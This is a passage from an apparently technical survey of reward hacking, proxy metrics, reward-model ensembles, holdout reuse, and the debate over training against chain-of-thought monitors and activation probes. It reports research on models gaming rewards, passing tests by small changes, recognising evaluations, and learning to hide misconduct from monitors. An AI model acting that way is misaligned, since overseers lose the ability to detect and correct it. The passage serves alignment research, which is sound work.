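| Best total | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| Later | 6 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Highest score | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

Training helps at first because refusal and accuracy are low, and the model can improve them with little loss of candour. After total quality peaks, each further point gained on the measured score lowers candour by more than a point. The scores do not show this loss. Adding a second accuracy test would not change the outcome, because the first already measures accuracy without error. When the metrics are used to judge total quality, the omission of candour acts as an error that they all share.

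Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every unmeasured attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower it a little more to raise the score. They also show when optimising any fixed score that omits an attribute will eventually drive total quality below any chosen level. Roughly, this happens when raising any attribute far enough becomes either impossible or not worth the loss in the others, and some unmeasured attribute can fall far enough.

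They consider several remedies. One is to hold the unmeasured attributes constant, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. In the example, however, fixing candour at 7 leaves no room for improvement, and a developer can't easily hold constant something that nobody measures. Another is to revise the score during training so that it always covers the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resource. Here the developer would start with refusal and accuracy and turn to candour once all three reached 5.2. This works if the system wastes no resources and changes slowly enough for people to react, but somebody must also notice what is happening to candour, even if only through occasional human review. Stopping early would also preserve most of the gain, but the developer can't tell from the measured score when to stop.

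### When a further metric helps

Economists have studied the same problem in pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. One teacher in South Carolina had already given pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

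In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a weighted sum of measured results. Raising the reward for one task draws effort away from the others, so the best contract can be a fixed wage, even if one task is easy to measure. More generally, the case for rewarding a task weakens as the tasks that compete with it become harder to measure. An accurate refusal test is therefore not by itself a reason for a developer to optimise refusal strongly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies are to restrict competing activities and to give tasks that are hard to measure to a different worker.

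The effect of improving one metric therefore depends on whether the tasks compete. In the economic terms summarised in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), two tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and *complements* if it makes effort on the other easier. Training for accuracy will tend to improve candour if the two are complements, but a better accuracy metric may make candour worse if they are substitutes.

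Adding a performance measure can reduce noise or bring the reward closer to what the employer values, two benefits that Feltham and Xie distinguished in a 1994 accounting model. In a simple version, each unit of effort on refusal, accuracy or candour is worth 1, and the cost of effort is half the sum of squared efforts. The best effort is then 1 on each attribute, with a net value of 1.5. If the developer rewards only refusal and accuracy, each with a weight of 1, effort is 1 on each of those and 0 on candour, and the net value is 1. Adding a second accuracy metric can reduce noise, but no choice of weights on these metrics will produce any effort on candour.

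If the developer now adds a metric that responds equally to accuracy and candour, and gives all three metrics a weight of 1, effort becomes (1, 2, 1). The net value is still 1, because the gain in candour only offsets the loss from excess effort on accuracy. Setting the old accuracy metric's weight to 0 changes effort to (1, 1, 1) and raises the net value to the full 1.5. A metric that covers something new may therefore add no value until the developer changes the weights.

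Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI systems with a fixed budget of effort. An attribute's influence on the system is λr + (1 − λ)w, where λ is how much the reward, rather than the developer's own goal, drives behaviour, r is the attribute's weight in the reward, and w is its true value to the developer. If no metric covers an attribute, r is 0, and they prove that the system never puts more effort into that attribute than the developer would want, and normally puts in less.

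Suppose a system has 90 units of effort to divide among four equally valuable attributes, with λ = 0.5 and a reward weight of 1 for each metric. If an attribute's quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the system gives each attribute effort in proportion to the square of that attribute's influence.

| Metrics | Refusal | Accuracy | Candour | Privacy | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
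| Refusal and accuracy | 36 | 36 | 9 | 9 | 18.0 |
| Add a second accuracy metric | 24 | 54 | 6 | 6 | 17.1 |
| Add a candour metric instead | 27.7 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 6.9 | 18.4 |
| All four attributes | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 19.0 |

The duplicate metric lowers total quality because it doubles the reward for accuracy. Halving the weight of each accuracy metric would prevent this. The candour metric raises the total but takes effort away from privacy, which still has no metric. That would do more harm than good if privacy failures were much more serious than other failures.

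A single judge could rate the whole response, and a score that increased with all four attributes in the right proportions would produce the ideal division of effort on its own. Wang and Huang's argument against relying on a single judge, that one score conveys only one dimension of feedback, is therefore unconvincing. However, a general instruction to rate "safety" does not guarantee that the score will reflect the attributes in the right proportions.

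Wang and Huang also argue that coverage shrinks as AI agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a new way. If every tool and every pair needs its own check, ten tools require 55 checks and a hundred require 5,050. A developer who can run only five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. Wang and Huang offer no experiment to support this, and many interactions may not need their own checks.

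The most promising response to the whole problem is to measure a broad range of behaviour. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a measured attribute can also improve an unmeasured one, as careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence. The metrics then need to cover different kinds of behaviour rather than every attribute. An unmeasured attribute is still partly neglected if it does not fully share in these improvements.

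### Reward hacking and correlated proxies

The failures so far involve scores that are related to quality before optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this relationship. A reward is an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the behaviour of a chosen starting model. Reward hacking occurs when a model optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the starting model.

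In one traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journey times. The two are correlated in ordinary human driving. But automated cars optimised for average speed learn to block the on-ramps, which speeds up the motorway and leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely.

When refusal and accuracy reach 6 in the three-attribute model above, candour has fallen from 7 to 3, but total quality is still 15, so this definition does not count the model as reward hacking. The definition covers overall harm but can miss serious harm to one attribute.

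Its main contribution is a guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of each reward under the starting model. Then

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in proxy)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model, minus 1, where the average is over the new model's answers. The guarantee doesn't cover answers that the starting model would never give.

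In the earlier example with three possible answers, the formula separates safe from unsafe optimisation of the same proxy, which the correlation alone can't do. There, r is 0.82 and the average quality is 0.74. If the model always gives the best answer, χ² is about 1 and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.07. The actual gain is 0.16. If the model always gives the rare, bad answer, χ² is 49 and the formula allows a loss of up to 0.38. The actual loss is 0.34.

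A bundle improves the guarantee by raising r. In the earlier example with 32 candidates, going from one metric to five with an error correlation of 0.5 reduces √(1 − r²) from 0.71 to 0.61. χ² can then be a third larger for the same gain in proxy score, measured in standard deviations.

Chi-squared also penalises rare answers much more heavily than KL does. The model whose error exceeded 1,000 on one answer in a hundred has a KL divergence of only 0.16, but a chi-squared divergence of about 200,000. A chi-squared penalty can therefore prevent that exploit if the error has a finite variance, but it doesn't show which attribute is missing.

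For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations that the models reach as well as their individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, slightly smaller insulin doses at each step led to dangerous glucose levels. The starting policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599 thousand. The best chi-squared penalty on situations and actions raised it to −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training on the true reward. In a pandemic simulation whose proxy omitted political costs, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. These results support limiting optimisation, but Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its effect on the true reward, which a developer usually can't observe.

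## Selecting with a test compared with training on it

Developers can also limit the pressure on a metric by keeping it out of training and using it only to accept or reject finished models. In March 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that this is much safer than training on the metric. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post about which metrics developers should train on, recounts his example. A developer has a list of training methods, and 10% of the resulting models are *aligned*, meaning they pursue the goals the developer intended. The developer also has a test that correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. However, a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make the model pass.

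Suppose the developer trains 1,000 models without using the test. Of the 100 aligned models, 90 pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 pass by mistake. Discarding the failures therefore raises the aligned share from 10% to 50%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

The odds start at 1 to 9, the test multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the result is 1 to 1.

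Suppose the developer instead penalises models during training for failing the test. If training makes the small change every time, all 900 misaligned models pass. The aligned models pass too, so the ratio in Bayes' rule falls to 1 and the aligned share stays at 10%. This assumes that training on the test makes no additional models aligned, which is open to dispute.

Selecting with a test usually takes more training runs than training on it. Only 18% of the models pass, so the developer needs between five and six full training runs on average to get one that does. A developer who can do only one run has an 82% chance of ending up with a model that failed, and only 1.2% of failed models are aligned.

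### Adding a second test

Suppose the developer requires a pass on two tests, each right 90% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ among models of the same status, the probability that both are wrong about a model is

P(both wrong) = 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

With ρ = 0.5, 5.5% of misaligned models and 85.5% of aligned ones pass both tests. Out of 1,000 models, about 86 aligned and 50 misaligned ones pass, so 63% of the models that pass are aligned.

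| Tests | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned share of passing models | Chance that at least one of 20 misaligned models passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 50% | 88% |
| Two, ρ = 0 | 1% | 90% | 18% |
| Two, ρ = 0.1 | 1.9% | 83% | 32% |
| Two, ρ = 0.5 | 5.5% | 63% | 68% |
| Two, ρ = 1 | 10% | 50% | 88% |

Almost all the damage comes from shared mistakes about misaligned models. The aligned share is 62% if those mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 and mistakes about aligned models are independent, and 90% if it is the other way round. A developer who wants to know whether two tests complement each other should therefore look at the misaligned models that pass them. For example, a model that recognises when it is being tested could pass both in the same way.

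Requiring models to pass more tests may not help. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 comes from all the tests giving the same result on half of the models and independent results on the rest. The aligned share of passing models is then 64% with three tests, 62% with five and 58% with ten. Each extra test rejects more aligned models but doesn't remove the 5% of misaligned models that pass every test.

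### Searching until a model passes

The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one candidate passes when a developer tries 20 and none is aligned. With one test, this chance is 88%. Adding a second test reduces it to 18% if the two tests are independent, but only to 68% if their correlation is 0.5.

This is consistent with the 50% in MacDermott's example. There, each new candidate has the same 10% chance of being aligned, whatever happened to the earlier ones. Let p be the probability that a candidate passes, and a the probability that it passes and is aligned. The developer keeps trying until one passes, so the probability that this model is aligned is

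a × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = a/p

With a = 0.09 and p = 0.18, that is 50%, whether the developer succeeds on the first attempt or the fiftieth.

Real candidates are rarely independent. One developer's models share data, designs and ideas about safety, so they may nearly all be aligned or nearly all be misaligned. Suppose the developer's methods are equally likely to produce aligned models 20% of the time or never. The average is still 10%, and if the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50%. But if the developer retries until a model passes, the probability falls to 35%, because some model will eventually pass even if the methods never produce an aligned one. If ten candidates fail and the eleventh passes, the probability is only 19%, because the failures are evidence that the methods don't work.

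Better tests help much more if the developer limits the number of attempts. In this example, with a limit of 20 attempts, a passing model has a 37% chance of being aligned if the developer uses one test, 47% with two tests at a correlation of 0.5, and 80% with two independent tests. Without a limit, the chance with two independent tests is only 48%.

### When results guide the next candidate

When a developer uses earlier results to design each new candidate, the search comes to resemble training, with people making the adjustments.

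*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains how repeated testing can make a *holdout*, a set of examples kept apart for testing, less reliable. Suppose the holdout has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a badly misleading score for any candidate fixed in advance. For ten such candidates, the chance of even one misleading score is at most one in 100,000. But if the developer designs each candidate after seeing whether the earlier ones passed, ten pass-or-fail results can lead to any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible next candidates. The upper bound on the chance of a misleading score for that next candidate alone is then about one in a thousand, and it doubles with each further result.

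They demonstrated the problem with 20,000 artificial examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to get more than 50% of new examples right. They used half of the examples for training and half as the holdout. They kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and wasn't too small, then combined the 500 most strongly correlated with it in the training half. The classifier scored over 63% on both halves. A developer could make the same mistake by trying hundreds of small changes to a model's training, keeping those that slightly raised its honesty score, and then testing the combination on the same questions.

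Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, is a program that controls the developer's access to the holdout. It compares a candidate's average score on the training examples with its average on the holdout. If the averages are close, it reports the training score, so the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold. Once the budget runs out, it stops reporting scores.

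While the budget lasts, every answer is close to the candidate's true average with high probability. The number of questions the developer can ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal a large gap. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared. In a version where 20 attributes did carry some information about the label, the method still found a good classifier. They used looser settings than their proof requires, so the experiment shows that the method can work in practice but doesn't test the guarantee.

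*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.01, a team can get only about 100 new scores, however often it submits.

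For k submissions and n test examples, the largest error under this rule grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, which reports every score almost exactly, a team can produce an error that grows like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by 10 but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter. Blum and Hardt demonstrated the difference with an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random answers, keeps the sets that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 examples, the majority vote appeared to do much better than chance, but it was no better than guessing on the other 8,000 examples. The Ladder's scores showed only a small bias.

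The protection weakens if several people use the same held-out test separately. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If ten teams at one company each check their models on the same held-out test, it would need about ten times as many questions as it would for one team, unless the teams share a single record of the best score.

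Overfitting from reuse is often milder in practice than these worst cases suggest. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a competition hosted by Kaggle and found little overfitting. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who use a holdout only to check for clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder's rule. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for existing benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. Automated search deserves more caution, because *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites evidence that methods that use earlier scores to choose the next training settings can substantially overfit the set used for tuning.

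Thresholdout and the Ladder protect only against errors that come from using a limited number of examples. They keep the reported score close to the average the model would get on all similar questions, but that average may still differ from the target quality. For example, if a judge gives higher scores to apologetic wording, hiding or replacing the questions won't correct it, so the developer needs a different metric.

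### Whether training on a test can raise the aligned share

Selection does better in MacDermott's comparison because training on the test leaves the aligned share at 10%. But training on an imperfect test could make more models aligned. Bayes' rule applies in both cases, so the outcome depends on how much the aligned share rises and how much accuracy the test loses. If training on a single test raised the aligned share to 60%, the developer would do better than the 50% selection gives, even if the test became useless, and would need only one run. Training would have to raise the share to 90% to match selection with two independent tests.

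Such a rise is plausible if the developer applies the test early in training, when the model is too weak to fake a good result, and the good behaviour persists as the model becomes more capable. The opposite can happen if the developer rewards models for admitting few mistakes, since this may favour models that hide their mistakes over honest ones that still make some.

A developer with two tests can also train on one and select with the other. In the following example, every model learns to pass a test used in training, and 90% of aligned models pass any test kept for selection. Before training, 10% of misaligned models pass each test, and the two tests' errors are independent.

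| Use of the two tests | Aligned share before selection | Misaligned models that pass selection | Aligned share after selection | Runs needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select with both | 10% | 1% | 90% | 11 |
| Train on one, no gain in alignment | 10% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train on one, some gain | 30% | 10% | 79% | 2.9 |
| Train on one, some gain, with spillover | 30% | 30% | 56% | 2.1 |
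| Train on both, some gain | 30% | 100% | 30% | 1 |

Selecting with both tests gives the best result but takes eleven runs, which few developers could afford for a large model. Training on one test and selecting with the other does nearly as well for about a quarter of the cost, provided that training doesn't make the held-out test less reliable. Experiments have measured this spillover between judges, and it removes much of the advantage. Here it triples the share of misaligned models that pass the held-out test, and the share of selected models that are aligned falls from 79% to 56%.

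The 30% in the table is an assumption, and a developer who had trained on both tests could not check it, because every model would pass whether the true share was 30% or 10%. Training on some tests may well be justified, but the evidence for it has to come from a test the developer has not trained on.

If models trained by one method keep failing the held-out test, a developer does better to drop that method than to keep choosing at random from the whole list. Doing this with small trial models would take much less compute. But each time the developer uses the test to choose a method, the test becomes a less reliable check on the final model.

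### Which metrics to hold out

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends dividing a varied set of metrics between training and evaluation, and asks how strongly the failures of the two groups correlate. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The post points out that developers already train on imperfect metrics whenever they use human ratings or model judges, and considers the results fairly good so far. It also suggests that, with enough variety, a developer might safely train on all the metrics, because good behaviour may be easier to learn than misconduct that scores well on every metric.

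A commenter on the post objects that a held-out metric is what would show whether this had happened. The author replies that developers can also reason about which outcome a training method makes more likely, and that parents don't usually avoid teaching good behaviour so that they can test for it later. The author admits that the analogy is imperfect and that people's intuitions about training runs are poor. The objection therefore stands, because such reasoning can help a developer choose a training method but is weak evidence that the finished model is safe.

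Researchers disagree most sharply about training on a model's internal activations, which some want to reserve entirely for checking. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues against a blanket ban in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He says all training optimises some stand-in for the behaviour developers want, so forbidding only the use of internals is an "isolated demand for rigor". Internals might also reveal things hard to judge from behaviour, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew it was being watched. Nanda defends research into these methods but does not claim to know whether developers should use them on their leading models.

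Bronson Schoen replies that what matters is whether a held-out detector remains. A developer who trains on behaviour can still look for misconduct in the chain of thought, and then in the activations that produce it. If training on the activations makes the warning signs disappear, the model may have learned to hide them, and the developer has no earlier stage to inspect. Nanda answers that developers can read activations with many different tools. If training defeats a simple linear probe, a more complex one may still work, and a probe for one concept may work when a probe for another fails. That is possible, but the spillover between judges that Wong and colleagues measured is a reason to test each tool after training rather than assume it still works.

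Nanda distinguishes between two ways of training on a probe. If the developer keeps the probe fixed during training, the model only has to evade that one probe, and the developer can probably fit a new one afterwards as a check. If the developer refits the probe every hundred steps, the model has to evade each new probe and may end up with activations that no probe can read. Nanda thinks refitting would probably make the training more effective, but it would also do more damage to later checks. He says he doesn't know whether a new probe would work after training against a fixed one.

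They also disagree about who has to provide the evidence. Schoen expects developers to adopt any useful technique unless someone has shown that it teaches models to hide misconduct, and thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda responds that outside researchers could easily run such experiments. He says they would also need to show that the damaged tool was worth protecting, and he does not yet trust any lie detector. His point about the tools is fair, but outside experiments help only if they come before developers adopt the technique.

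*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes commentary by Daniel Kokotajlo, who applies similar reasoning to the chain of thought. A developer who rewards only results will get a lot of reward hacking, but much of it will be visible in the model's written reasoning. Adding a reward for good reasoning can remove the visible signs and leave the hacking in place. He therefore considers either reward acceptable alone but opposes combining them.

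Another commenter wants at least one test, preferably the chain of thought, that developers never train on, and would also rule out training on anything remotely similar to it. The post's author agrees that such tests are valuable but doubts that a model will reason well in high-stakes situations if its developer never trains it on anything close to them. The author would accept some extra correlation between training and evaluation metrics in return for better training. In the example with two tests, that trade helps only if training improves alignment enough. With the spillover shown there, training on one test would have to raise the aligned share from 10% to at least 25% to match selection with the other test alone.

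## Experiments with several reward models

A developer who trains on every available metric has no independent way to tell whether target quality improved. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by choosing a measure of target quality in advance and leaving it out of the optimisation. Most of these experiments use reward models and aim at helpful answers, good summaries or correct mathematics rather than safety, but they still directly test whether several metrics are harder to exploit through optimisation than one.

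### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they call the *gold* model, because collecting enough judgements from people would have cost too much. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as the preferred one. They used most of these preferences to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and tracked the gold score throughout.

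The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The fall is called *overoptimisation*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas describe the gold score:

best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at 1.00 when the developer chooses among about 150 answers, and drops to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

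Larger proxies and more training data both reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but their scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same gain, so a safe divergence limit for one method doesn't apply to the other.

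The formula also gives an estimate for using several reward models in sequence. Suppose a developer divides training into k equal stages and fits a new reward model to fresh preferences before each one. Each stage covers a distance of d/k, so the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Gao and colleagues predict that the new reward models add βd log k to the final gold score. They derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add together, but they did not test the prediction.

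These experiments treat the gold model as correct by definition, so they can't reveal its errors. If human raters prefer answers that only look helpful, a gold model trained on their choices will score those answers higher too, and a proxy that learns the same mistake will count as accurate. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work. It matters even more for ensembles, because every proxy is trained on the same gold labels. If all the proxies learn the gold model's mistakes, the ensemble will look safer than it is. An anchor that shares the judges' biases has the same problem.

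### Mean, minimum and a penalty for disagreement

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained to predict the same preferences. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies, which had 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. All five proxies started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data, differing only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Coste and colleagues also repeated the experiments with 25% of the gold model's preferences reversed, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time.

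They compared three rules for aggregating the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The next table shows how the rules treat three answers whose true qualities are 5, 5.5 and 5, with half the variance as the penalty in the third rule.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy overrates it | 9, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.8 | 5 | 4.5 |
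| All five are right | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| All five overrate it | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean ranks the first answer above the second because of a single error. The minimum and the penalty correct this, but no rule helps with the third answer.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules did better than a single proxy. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Neither the minimum nor the penalty showed any overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

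Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the gold score eventually fell under every rule, although it fell less with the minimum or the variance penalty than with a single proxy. With either of those two rules, a KL weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent the fall without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single proxy, Coste and colleagues needed a weight of 0.2, which also limited how much the gold score improved.

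Disagreement among the proxies helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the language model trained on the mean, but grew by only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean apparently led the model to answers that some of the proxies overrated and others didn't. Using four proxies instead of three noticeably improved the results, but adding a fifth helped little.

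Coste and colleagues conclude that conservative rules "practically eliminate" overoptimisation in best-of-n selection. Their set-up favours this result because they trained the proxies on the gold model's choices, so the proxies' errors came mostly from limited data, small model size and random label noise. Real preference data can also contain consistent biases, which would push all five proxies in the same direction.

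### Differences in pretraining and errors that remain

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human preferences and varied how much the members of an ensemble had in common. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models that each came from a different pretrained model with ensembles of five that all came from the same one.

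The 25 reward models performed similarly on ordinary answers. The largest ones predicted human preferences between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half of the time. Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

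Using a different set of labels is not enough to make a held-out metric independent. When one reward model was used to select the answer it scored highest, others built on the same pretrained model also tended to overrate that answer, while those with different pretraining gave it significantly lower scores. In an earlier experiment, Bai and colleagues trained with one reward model and measured the result with another, fitted to separate preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this understated reward hacking, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

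Ensembles also worked better when their reward models had different pretraining. In best-of-n selection of summaries, a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time when selected with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with the mean of five that didn't. On a third task, which rewarded only factual consistency, ensembles of either kind helped little.

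In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single reward models and rarest with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. Its measured extent also depended on the judge. PaLM 2, a general language model that had never seen the ensemble's preference data, detected more reward hacking than a larger reward model trained on that data. That reward model probably shared some of the ensemble's errors, as a gold model can.

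Eisenstein and colleagues describe five changes in the output that none of their ensembles prevented:

- Answers in list format rose from about 8% of the preference data to roughly 50% of the trained assistant's output.
- Summaries of online posts became twice as long.
- They also copied much more from the original, and the longest sequence of characters in common doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
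- They also left out numbers, which made them less specific.

In each case, every reward model in the ensemble scored the changed output higher. The preference data probably contained a weak pattern, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which every reward model extended far beyond the examples in the data. This is extremal failure in all the reward models at once, so there was no disagreement between them to reveal the problem.

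Reward models in an ensemble can also have different zero points. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only that one answer should score higher than another, so adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt doesn't change how well it fits the training data. Suppose one reward model gives two answers 3 and 2, and another gives them −4 and −5. The minimum then comes from the second reward model for both answers, and the first has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

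### Cheaper ensembles

Pretraining five language models takes a lot of compute, and so does running five reward models on every answer during training. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposed using less compute by fine-tuning several reward models from the same pretrained model, then averaging their weights into one reward model. For a linear model, averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the predictions. Neural networks are not linear, but fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model tend to be close enough for the averaged weights to work. In reinforcement learning on a summarisation task, a language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single unaveraged reward model.

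The method relies on shared pretraining, so it can't use differences in pretraining, the source of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. It also produces only one score, so a developer can't take the minimum of the original reward models' scores or check whether they disagree without keeping and running those models as well.

Other researchers have tried to get several scores with less computation, either by giving one language model several output layers or by training a separate set of small weight adjustments, known as LoRA, for each member of the ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model made by merging several specialised parts, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of output layers. This fits the pattern in the other experiments, because reward models that share everything except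 the last layer have little room to make different errors.

### Choosing among 32 answers to mathematics problems

Gold models and model judges leave some doubt about what counts as quality. Afrin and Shihab avoided this in their 2026 audit by using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems. Five judges scored the answers, and Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 possible panels, from single judges to all five. They used 200 of the problems to fit the aggregation rules and estimate errors, and kept the other 120 for the final comparison.

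The panel of five overstated the quality of its chosen answers by 0.107 less than a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). Its choices were correct 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The normal model predicts this much larger effect on overstatement for judges with correlated errors.

Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of using the five judges to choose among all 32 answers. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the 120 final problems.

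| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on error covariances | 13 |

The best rules beat the plain mean by one problem, well within the margin of error, and still failed to pick a correct answer on 31 of the 44 problems that had one. The rules differed more clearly in how much they overstated quality. Choosing by the best single judge overstated it by 0.104 more than the mean did, and only the covariance-based weights did no worse than the mean.

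This seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' finding that the minimum and the variance penalty work better than the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues' results seem to conflict with it too, since they found only small differences between rules in best-of-n selection, with the mean usually at or near the top. The number of candidate answers may explain part of the conflict. Coste and colleagues chose among up to 12,500 answers, while the other two experiments used at most 64 and 32. A larger set is more likely to include an answer that one reward model drastically overrates, and the minimum helps most in that case. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying both the number of answers and the label noise in a single experiment.

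In the audit, the small language model solved only 3% of the items, so the comparison depends on a few correct answers to one kind of problem. A judge's skill at spotting correct arithmetic is also weak evidence of its skill at spotting dishonesty. Afrin and Shihab's bound on the winner's error was too loose to be informative on these arithmetic problems.

An earlier version of the audit used answers from two small language models and measured their quality with a separate reward model. The effective number for a panel of four reward models from three families was only about 1.5. Compared with a single reward model, the panel reduced overstatement by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. These figures are less reliable than those from the 31 panels, because Afrin and Shihab tested only one panel of four, and noise in the separate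 reward model can make the panel's errors look more correlated than they are.

They also checked how much the choice of outside measure matters. Two held-out reward models from different families ranked answers to the mathematics problems with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, so answers that one rated highly tended to get low ratings from the other. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same ensemble depending on which one they used as the gold model for open-ended answers.

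### Adding rewards for different properties

The reward models in an ensemble all measure the same thing. Developers also combine rewards for different properties, such as honesty, style and length, usually in a weighted sum. The weights can be misleading, because a reward that varies more from answer to answer has more influence.

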